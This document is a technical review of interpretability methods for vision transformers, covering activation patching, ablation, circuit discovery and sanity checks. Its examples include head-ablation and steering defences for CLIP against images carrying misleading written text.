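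Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process the tokens in sequence. Removing all the blocks of one type together lowered accuracy by up to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing them individually. An analyst who removes parts one at a time and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't need them. Likewise, if disabling a head that responds to grass has no effect, the model may still be using grass as a shortcut through another head.

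### Building the corrupted image

An analyst can corrupt a text prompt by changing only the landmark, from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Images don't allow an equivalent swap because, as Joseph and colleagues note in their paper on the Prisma toolkit, visual input is continuous and patches don't come from a fixed dictionary. The analyst has to make the corrupted image, and her method determines what the experiment tests.

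| Corrupted version of the collie photograph | What a successful patch can trace |
|---|---|
| Strong noise on every token | Any visual information the answer needs |
| Blur | Fine detail, such as the texture of the fur |
| Dog removed and the gap filled in | The presence of the dog |
| Dog replaced by a cat in the same field | What separates a collie from a cat |
| Coat recoloured | The colour of the coat |

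Adding noise is the easiest way to corrupt an input. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) added enough noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one component at a time. But noise produces inputs unlike anything in training. When Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps in language models, the two methods identified different heads in the same circuit. In a test of factual recall, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swaps instead.

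Inpainting removes an object and fills the gap with plausible background, which keeps the image closer to a real photograph. *Seeing Through Circuits* suggests using it to remove an object, such as a zebra, while leaving the image's other statistics largely unchanged, but notes that this is difficult. The filled area may contain artefacts or new objects, and the model may respond to those as well as to the zebra's absence.

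Edits can be more precise. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) paired images of objects in altered colours with standard versions. Copying a whole layer's activations from the standard version changed vision-language models' answers from the colour shown to the object's usual colour. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flipped photographs horizontally for questions whose answer was "left" or "right", and kept only the pairs where the model answered correctly for both versions. A flip leaves the content of the photograph intact, but it works only for questions whose answer depends on orientation, not for questions such as what breed a dog is.

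Patching can reveal only what differs between the two images. If the analyst removes the dog but keeps the field, both images contain grass, and a head that raises the collie logit in response to grass will behave much the same in both. She could then trace the answer to the dog and miss the model's reliance on grass. To test for that shortcut, she needs another pair of images showing the same dog on grass and on carpet.

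### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation needs no corrupted image, but the analyst still has to choose a replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a dataset. Resampled ablation uses the part's activation on another image, which is a realistic value for that part but may not fit the rest of the current image.

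Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the original input, $a'$ its activation on a matched input from the opposite class, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{(a - a')/2}$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the signal that separates the two classes, and −1 reverses it. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on the collie and 1 on a matching photograph of a cat, the midpoint is 3, and setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of $\lambda = (v - 3)/2$.

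| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |
| Dataset mean, if it is 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Resampled from the cat | 1 | −1 |
| Resampled from another collie, if it is 4.5 there | 4.5 | 0.75 |

In this example, zero ablation changes the neuron's value for the collie more than substituting its value from the cat photograph does, even though zero ablation looks like simple removal. Resampling from another collie barely changes the value. Two studies of the same neuron could therefore disagree about its importance just because they used different replacements. Ahmad and colleagues tested their scale on language models, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

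Kousar and Zia used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to test how much of an ablation's damage comes merely from the size of the change. They replaced each block's output with its mean, then applied the same change at the same place with its entries shuffled, which kept its size exactly the same. In DeiT-Small, a supervised ViT, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one, so the content of those blocks mattered. In the smallest MambaVision model, the average difference was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Ablating a block in that model lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, and most of that loss apparently came from the size and position of the change.

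### Turning patching into a heatmap

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, used patching to score regions of an image. Their method, CAAP, starts from a run on a blank white image. For each patch $p$ of the photograph $x$, it copies the activations of $p$ and its immediate neighbours, a 3 × 3 block, into the blank run. It does this at every layer up to two thirds of the model's depth, and the remaining layers then run normally. The patch's score is

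$$A(p) = f_y\left(\text{blank run with the block around } p \text{ copied from } x\right)$$

where $f_y$ is the model's score for class $y$. Giving each patch its own copy of the class token makes it possible to compute all the scores together.

The cutoff reflects how tokens change with depth. In the early and middle layers, patches of the same object mostly exchange information with each other, while in later layers they exchange more with the background. Copying a single patch without its neighbours gave the worst results. Replacing the white image with black, grey or noise had little effect on how well the map predicted the model's behaviour.

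Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on 500 ImageNet images, using two tests. Deletion covers the highest-scoring regions first and tracks how fast the class score falls. Insertion starts from a blurred image and reveals the highest-scoring regions first. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Model | CAAP | Best of the ten others | Same blocks pasted in as pixels |
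|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 13.9 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| DeiT3-L/16 (a supervised ViT) | 33.3 | 35.8 | 31.2 |

CAAP was clearly ahead on three of the four models. The last column is a baseline that pastes the pixels of each block into the blank image. The paper reports lower differences for this baseline, from 10.6 to 22.2, but they don't match the insertion and deletion scores it gives, so the table uses differences calculated from those scores. On these figures, pasting pixels was slightly better than all ten established methods on CLIP and DINOv2. The gain from copying internal activations instead of pixels ranged from 17 points on ViT-L to only 2 on DeiT3.

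Izadi and colleagues also checked whether the brightest point of each map fell on the object. On ViT-L, CAAP's did in 73.4% of images, compared with 53.1% for the best other method, but on DINOv2 CAAP scored 41.4% and another method scored 45.3%. This is a questionable test of an explanation, because if a model recognises collies by the grass, an accurate map should highlight the grass, which would count as wrong here.

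CAAP tests whether a region's activations are sufficient to support the class when the rest of the image is blank, not whether the original decision needed them. The copied tokens may also carry evidence from pixels outside the bright region, as with the "despair" feature that fired on a patch of floor.

### Disabling the heads that pass on written text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used ablation to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. They studied five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, and first trained probes on the class token to predict which word they had written on each image. The probes did poorly in early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the model and exceeded 99% accuracy in the last layer. Accuracy rose after attention blocks but not after MLPs, so they looked for the attention heads responsible.

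They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by how much of the class token's attention to the patches fell on the writing:

$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to patch $t$ in image $x$. In ViT-B, a few heads had scores more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the model. The highest-scoring head also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary photographs, so it was not just detecting the artificial text.

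Hufe and colleagues then worked down the ranking and set each head's contribution to the class token to zero, leaving the patch tokens unchanged. They kept a head disabled only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images would have fallen by a percentage point, or after ten heads in a row gave no improvement. The procedure requires no retraining.

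The table shows accuracy before and after on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives the unmodified model's accuracy when a text detector finds and blurs the writing.

| Model | Heads disabled | Ordinary images | Images with misleading text | Text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
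| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

Disabling at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points, with almost no loss on ordinary images. The largest losses on other datasets were 1.7 points for aircraft and 1.2 for food, both in ViT-L. A second experiment gradually shifted the same heads' attention. Moving it from the patches to the class token itself weakened the attacks, and moving it back strengthened them. This is good evidence that the heads carry the written word to the output.

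The defence also worked on words written on sticky notes, although the researchers had chosen the heads using digitally added text. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 such attacks, it raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0%, while Defense-Prefix reached 62.2%. Defense-Prefix did much better on the Materzyńska set, where it reached 82.8% and disabling heads reached 60.6%. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling the heads chosen for that model raised it to 81.4%.

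The method has clear limits as a practical defence. The modified models still scored 6 to 14 points lower on images with misleading text than on ordinary images. Blurring the text worked better on all five models, though it requires running a text detector on every image. The modified models are also much worse at reading, with ViT-L's accuracy on a word recognition test falling from 65.8% to 35.5%. The patch tokens still contain information about the text, so systems that use them, as many vision-language models do, may remain vulnerable.

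Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the defence. They argue that such tests aren't feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable, which rules out the usual gradient methods. But an attacker could do without gradients by trying many words, fonts and positions and keeping whatever works. As with the SAE defence, the evidence covers only fixed sets of attacks.

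### From the tested images to others

A successful intervention shows directly that changing the targeted part of the model changes the output, for the images tested and the replacement used. Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise that patching results do not establish how the model behaves outside the distribution of inputs tested.

Testing only a small number of images limits what can be claimed even about similar images. Huang and Chang checked their patterns on 20 pairs. If those were a random sample and all 20 agreed, exceptions could still make up to about 14% of such pairs, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to images of the same kind, black shapes aligned exactly with the model's patches, so it doesn't provide an error rate for a task like counting people in a photograph.

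Testing on a different kind of image gives stronger evidence. For example, heads selected using digital text also mattered for images with sticky notes. But the effect may not be the same size on the new images. On the Materzyńska set, disabling the selected heads raised accuracy by 31 points in ViT-B but only 9 in ViT-G, even though the two models had similar gains on ImageNet-100.

A measured effect may also change when another part of the model does. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally can't test for this, because two parts may interact in ways that appear only when both change. They instead alter the upstream part and then measure the downstream part's effect again. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the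 original measurement remained a good estimate for that pair. An engineer who disables CLIP's text heads and later prunes or retrains the model would need to repeat the measurement, since backup heads could let the written word affect the output again.

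## Finding whole circuits in vision transformers

Patching one head at a time shows which heads matter for an answer, but not how they work together. Circuit discovery looks for all the parts or connections that a behaviour needs, then tests whether that subset still works when the rest of the model carries no useful signal. Some researchers build circuits from neurons or features, and others from the connections between attention heads and MLPs.

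### Neurons or connections

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) links neurons across layers into circuits for individual visual concepts. In ViT-type models, removing a circuit's neurons lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.81. The models clearly need these neurons, but the test doesn't show that the neurons are enough on their own, or which of them pass information to which.

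Defining a circuit by its connections, or edges, allows finer distinctions than defining it by its neurons. Suppose a head in layer 4 detects stripes, and its output helps one later MLP recognise zebras and another recognise tabby cats. A neuron-based circuit for "zebra" must include or exclude the whole head, but an edge-based circuit can include only the head's connection to the first MLP. Each block's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so an analyst can change one term of the sum for one receiving block only.

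### Counting the edges

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Nina Żukowska and colleagues brought edge-based circuits to ViTs with a method called Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). Their graph has an edge from each sender to every later block that reads its output. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 157 senders, which are the embedded input, 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

The attention block in layer $\ell$ reads from $1 + 13(\ell-1)$ senders, and the MLP in the same layer reads from $13\ell$, because it also receives the output of that layer's attention heads. Summing over 12 layers gives the totals below.

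| Edges leading into | Separate input for each head | One shared input per attention block |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10,440 | 870 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Logits | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 11,611 | 2,041 |

Counting each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs would raise the total to 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports the same number for GPT-2 small, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads.

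Vi-CD has to test every edge at least once, so the researchers gave each attention block a single shared input. This cuts the number of edges by a factor of 5.7 without changing what the model computes. But the search can no longer identify which head in a block uses a piece of information. For example, a circuit can only include the connections from the stripe head to all 12 heads of layer 7 or to none of them.

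### Removing edges one at a time

For each class, the researchers took 128 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. ForAug, an existing dataset, supplied a second version of each, with the object cut out and the gap filled in. They ran the model on both versions and stored the outputs. During the search, block $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\right]$$

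where $r_u(x)$ is what sender $u$ contributes on the original image, $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is what it contributes on the inpainted one, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not.

The search starts with every edge in the circuit. It switches one edge to its value from the inpainted image and measures the change in the target class's logit. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays out; otherwise, it goes back in. The search then tests the next edge with all earlier removals still in place.

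Testing edges in sequence also makes the search less likely to miss redundant heads. If two heads can supply the same signal, the search may remove one, but it then keeps the other because removing both would lose the signal.

The faithfulness test then measures how often the model still predicts the right class when only the circuit's edges carry information from the original image. On a supervised ViT-B, accuracy was nearly perfect with under 10% of the edges, or about 200 of the 2,041. The researchers had picked a threshold for each class to keep over 80% of performance with as few edges as possible. High accuracy was therefore partly a condition of the search, and the small number of edges is the more informative result.

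### Faster estimates from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges individually. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to estimate the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score for an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input, taken on the clean run. In effect, EAP assumes that the loss changes along a straight line.

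That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the output equals an edge's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. If the activation is 3 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient is zero at an activation of 3, so EAP scores the edge as irrelevant.

Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. With five steps, the activation in this example takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first step and 0 at the rest, so its average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The estimate is still too low, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

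On GPT-2 small, EAP's circuit for subject-verb agreement was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges. EAP had underrated the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the other methods ranked highly. Syed and colleagues had already found a weak relation between EAP's scores and true patching effects in a small language model, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. EAP was still better overall than sequential search at recovering circuits that people had found by hand, and Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then searching what remained.

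That recommendation may not suit ViTs. In the tests on ViT-B, EAP did little better than removing edges at random, so using it as a first filter could discard edges the circuit needs. EAP-IG did better, but Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser at comparable accuracy. Results were similar for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32.

### Different circuits for the same class

The researchers repeated the search 20 times per class with different sets of 128 photographs. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard overlap of 0.6 to 0.8. At that overlap, two circuits of 200 edges each share about 150 to 178 edges, whereas two random circuits of that size would share about 20. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

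Related classes also shared more edges than unrelated ones. The circuit for Pembroke corgis was more similar to the one for Cardigan corgis than to the one for revolvers, and the revolver circuit resembled those for rifles.

*Seeing Through Circuits* attributes the variation between runs to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. But overlap rose steadily as the number of photographs increased from 8 to 128, so some of the variation probably comes from small samples. Either way, an edge's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that edge. For circuits made of neurons, a newer method called certified circuits can guarantee that a neuron stays in the circuit under limited changes to the dataset.

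### Why Vi-CD can't find background shortcuts

Inpainting keeps the savannah behind the zebra in both images, so the search removes edges that carry only background information, even if the model relies on them heavily. The researchers present this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object, but it also means that Vi-CD can't rule out a background shortcut.

The background also affects the faithfulness test. Edges outside the circuit still carry activations from the inpainted image, which contains the savannah. The circuit's 200 edges may therefore depend on evidence from the other 1,800 to reach the right answer. The effect could be large, since Vilas and colleagues found that background tokens often pointed to the correct class even with the object's tokens removed.

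One way to account for this is to measure a circuit's performance from the corrupted baseline, as Hanna and colleagues do, using the same formula as for the share a patch recovers. If a model names the class in 100% of the original photographs and 30% of the inpainted ones, a circuit with 90% accuracy scores (90 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 86%. A circuit with 35% accuracy scores 7%, because the background alone accounts for most of its correct answers.

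Another way is to replace the activations outside the circuit with averages over many images. This would also remove most of the background information and would probably require a larger circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that small changes in the ablation method can substantially change a circuit's faithfulness score, and concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation.

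An analyst could look for a background shortcut by running the same search on image pairs that differ only in the background. ForAug is designed to combine objects with new backgrounds, so suitable images should be easy to produce.

### A circuit that always answers "zebra"

The main faithfulness test uses only images of the target class. A circuit that output "zebra" for every image would score 100% on it, although it would be right on only 0.1% of a test set with equal numbers of images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The search doesn't rule out such a circuit either, because it measures the zebra logit only on zebra photographs.

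An appendix to *Seeing Through Circuits* describes a better test. The researchers took circuits for ten ImageNet classes in CLIP, combined them in pairs, and ran each combined circuit on images of both classes. A circuit that always gave the same answer would score 50%. They report that the combined circuits could distinguish the two classes without further training. They also tested random circuits of similar size, a useful control because they receive the same background information from outside the circuit.

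This is incomplete evidence against the constant-answer explanation. The ten classes come from Imagenette, a set chosen to be easy to classify. Telling a church from a golf ball, two of its classes, is much easier than telling a zebra from a horse. The researchers also included only circuits that had already passed the one-class test. Because they combined two circuits each time, the result doesn't show how a single circuit behaves on images of other classes.

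They also searched directly for circuits that separate two classes. Most edges in these circuits appeared in the circuits of both classes, so much of a "zebra circuit" may be used for recognising objects in general. However, the comparison pooled edges from all runs for each class, which makes shared edges more likely.

Hanna and colleagues' work on language models suggests checking a circuit more directly by running it on a task it was not selected for. Their circuit for naming a word's category reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on matching capitals to countries, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. They suspect the category circuit did well partly because it was larger. For a ViT, the equivalent would be to run the zebra circuit on photographs of horses and count how often it classifies them as zebras.

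### Suppressing the circuit for written words

The same search can find the edges through which written words mislead CLIP. An image with writing replaces the original, and the same image without writing replaces the inpainted version. The two images differ only in the text, so the background problem does not arise.

For each sender in the circuit, the researchers computed the average difference $v$ between its outputs with and without the writing. They then subtracted that direction from its output $h$ wherever it was present:

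$$h' = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The strength $\alpha$ controls how much of the direction the edit removes, and ReLU prevents the edit from adding it where it was absent. The table gives averages over 13 words that had worked well as attacks.

| Style of writing | Attack success | Accuracy without writing | Accuracy with writing |
|---|---|---|---|
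| Large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Text along the border (bezel) | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

The researchers chose the strength at which attack success fell by about 90%, so that fall was expected, and the important result is the loss of accuracy. For large and small text, accuracy on ordinary images fell by just over one percentage point, but for text along the border it fell by more than seven.

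The attack's success rates before the defence is applied are oddly similar across the three styles. In the defence experiment, the word "church" started at 46.5% as large text, 46.9% as small texts and 48.3% along the border. In a separate measurement, the rates were 48.5%, 74.9% and 75.4%. The three rows may therefore differ more in the images used to build the defence than in those used to test it. If so, the evidence for small text and borders is weaker than it looks.

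Random controls support the claim that the circuit carries information about the written word. Steering random edges reduced attack success much less than steering the chosen edges did, with a similar loss of accuracy. Steering random edges from outside the circuit barely reduced attack success until the model's performance collapsed, and at some settings it made the attacks more successful. This is good evidence that the chosen edges matter, similar to the evidence for the heads that Dyslexify disabled. Neither defence was tested against an attacker who knew about it.

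In the RoCOCO benchmark, a model has to match images to captions, some of which contain inserted words about danger. CLIP wrongly retrieved the altered captions for 11.68% of images. Steering the circuits for assault rifles, revolvers and rifles lowered this to between 4.86% and 5.69%. As a control, steering random edges lowered it to around 9%, so about 40% of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

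### Circuits of features in the residual stream

An analyst can't tell what information passes between a head and an MLP just from the edge connecting them. The residual replacement model (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, NeurIPS 2025) builds circuits from SAE features so that the analyst can interpret each step.

The researchers trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. At every layer, the activation becomes a sum of features plus an error term for whatever the SAE missed. They averaged each feature over all tokens and estimated the importance of a link from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer as

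$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \; \nabla_u d \; (u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the class logit minus the mean of all logits, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The first gradient estimates how much $d$ affects the answer, and the second estimates how much $u$ affects $d$. The method picks the $k$ most important features in the last layer, then the $k$ features in the previous layer with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the first layer. It takes a few seconds per image.

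In one example, the researchers kept three features per layer to explain how a ViT recognised a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominated the early layers, a feature for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and became one for round fruits by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9.

The circuit is readable partly because it leaves so much out. It omits the attention heads and MLPs, so it shows that "green" contributes to "Granny Smith" but not which of these components links them. Averaging over tokens also removes each feature's location. In most layers of this example, the strongest link joined two features that pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the model was often just carrying a feature forward.

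To validate the circuits, the researchers used 1,500 ImageNet photographs and three measures. Faithfulness is how much of the class score remains when every feature outside the circuit takes its median value. The second measure is how much of the score disappears when the circuit's own features take their medians. The third, which they call causality, is how much the circuit's later features weaken after the removal of its earlier ones. These are the results for the supervised ViT, in per cent:

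| Circuit | Score kept by the circuit | Score lost without it | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 78.1 | 35.6 |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4 | 94.2 | not measured |
| Features, basic method | 64.9 | 94.2 | 46.9 |
| Features, full method | 94.1 | 99.6 | 54.5 |

The full method selects features by their links and corrects for noisy gradients, a known problem in ViTs. It beat the basic method on all three measures in both models, keeping 85.1% of the score in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP.

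These figures summarise circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so they do not show that three features per layer are enough to recognise an apple. High scores on the second measure are also easy to get, since removing random features scored 78.1. Causality tests the arrows in the diagram most directly, and on that measure the circuits beat random features by about 19 points. This supports the claim that earlier features in a circuit influence later ones, but does not show that every arrow is correct.

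### Removing seven known shortcuts

The same researchers then studied seven ImageNet classes for which earlier work had found shortcuts. They traced the circuit for one photograph per class, manually picked out the misleading feature in layer 9, and ablated it. The features included graffiti for freight cars, bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas, and tennis courts or players for rackets.

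The measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that a photograph of the real class scores higher than one containing only the misleading cue. A value of 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Ablation raised the average AUC from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images for a class, reached 0.917. Ablating one feature found in one photograph therefore achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement, and the effect carried over to other photographs.

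Unlike Vi-CD, this method can find shortcuts in the background. It compares each feature with its median over the dataset instead of with an inpainted copy of the same scene, so a eucalyptus tree or a tennis court can appear in the circuit.

However, the researchers already knew which shortcut to look for in each class and chose photographs that contained it. The experiment doesn't show how often the method would miss an unknown shortcut, or how often an analyst would mistake a harmless feature for one. The comparison also lacks a control that removes another feature from the same circuit. At an AUC of 0.904, the misleading photograph scored higher in almost one comparison in ten.

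### Looking for shortcuts in the weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to find shortcuts without naming them in advance. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which rebuild each MLP's output from features in the same layer and all earlier ones. A transcoder's weights are the same for every image, so an analyst can calculate how strongly one feature feeds another without choosing an image. The strength is the dot product of the direction the first feature writes and the direction the second reads.

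The raw strengths were misleading because two features can have a strong link but almost never be active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each strength by how often both features were active in a set of images. They tested the adjusted strengths on 50 ImageNet classes by averaging out the ten most important features for each class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. When they chose the features by raw strength instead, it fell to 48%. With random features removed, accuracy was 66%.

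The correction makes the circuit more useful but also makes it depend on the dataset again. If collies and carpets rarely appear together in the images used, any link between them will have little weight in the circuit. The calculation also follows only paths inside the transcoder and leaves out attention, which would carry information about grass from a background patch to the class token.

Chen and colleagues flag possible shortcuts by comparing the strength of the link between two features with how often those features occur together. They report that editing the circuits of individual images beat earlier methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds. This is evidence that the circuits help correct a known shortcut, which is easier than finding every unknown one.

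Any circuit found this way also describes the transcoders that stand in for the model's MLPs. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) found that their transcoders reproduced about 85% to 95% of the variation in CLIP's MLP outputs, with the largest errors in the middle layers. Accuracy held up when they replaced the MLPs only in later layers, or only for the class token. Replacing more of the model lets errors build up from layer to layer, so a circuit that runs through the patch tokens of early layers may describe the transcoders better than it describes CLIP.

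## Tests with random networks, repeated runs and alternative explanations

A heatmap, a dictionary of features or a circuit can look convincing even when it reveals little about the model. Several groups have therefore tested the methods themselves, for example by running them on untrained networks. Most of this work is on language models, so it more often provides a reason to run a test on ViTs than results that apply to them directly.

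### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

An untrained network has the same layers as a trained one, but its weights are random. If a method produces equally convincing explanations of both, those explanations are not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test for heatmaps of image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using convolutional networks and small MLPs. In Inception v3, they replaced the weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the heatmap each time. Maps made from plain gradients changed, but those made with Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, stayed the same however much of the network was random. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

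*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the random-we

ights test depends on the images. When each image held several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. With a single object on a plain background, a correct map and an edge map may look much the same. There is less evidence on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a ViT variant called HiT, whose maps changed strongly when the weights were random, but this does not show that the maps of other ViTs are reliable.

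SAEs have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights of the same mean and variance. Another language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to pick out the words that activated it. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, which destroyed the structure of the text.

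In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they kept responding to only one or a few. The score measured how easy a feature was to describe, not whether training had produced it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, this SAE scored 0.728 on a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, against 0.720 for an ordinary SAE. But the restriction is fairly loose, since a direction can satisfy it and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. With completely fixed random directions, the score fell to 0.562.

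Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The features they missed were mostly the rare ones. If SAEs trained on ViTs behave the same way, they could easily miss a shortcut that appears in few images.

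Korznikov and colleagues visually compared features from trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP's ViT-B/32. Some features from the trained SAEs showed clearer concepts in layers 3 and 9, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. CLIP itself was trained in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show what features an SAE would learn from a ViT with random weights.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

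In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability is prone to similar false discoveries. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternative explanations.

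For the random-network test, this means counting how often a random network does as well as the trained one. If the method scores $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network and $T_b$ on each of $B$ random networks, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe for grass scores 90% on a trained ViT. If none of 20 ViTs with random weights reaches 90%, then $p = 1/21$, or 0.048. If one does, $p = 2/21$, or 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

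The paper applied this test to the language model BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers. Some visual properties should behave similarly. Greenness is a simple function of the pixels, so a probe may well detect "grass" in a random ViT. The useful measure is how much better the probe does on the trained ViT.

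### Two circuits for one behaviour

A method can pass the random-network test and still give the wrong explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces many of the field's problems to non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Its worked example is easy to adapt to images.

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 when a photograph contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and the model answers "dog" if either head outputs 1. An analyst tests a circuit by setting every head outside it to 0. Head A alone reproduces all the model's answers, and so does head B alone, so the test can't distinguish between the two circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because each has one head. Testing more photographs doesn't help either, because both heads give the same output on every photograph.

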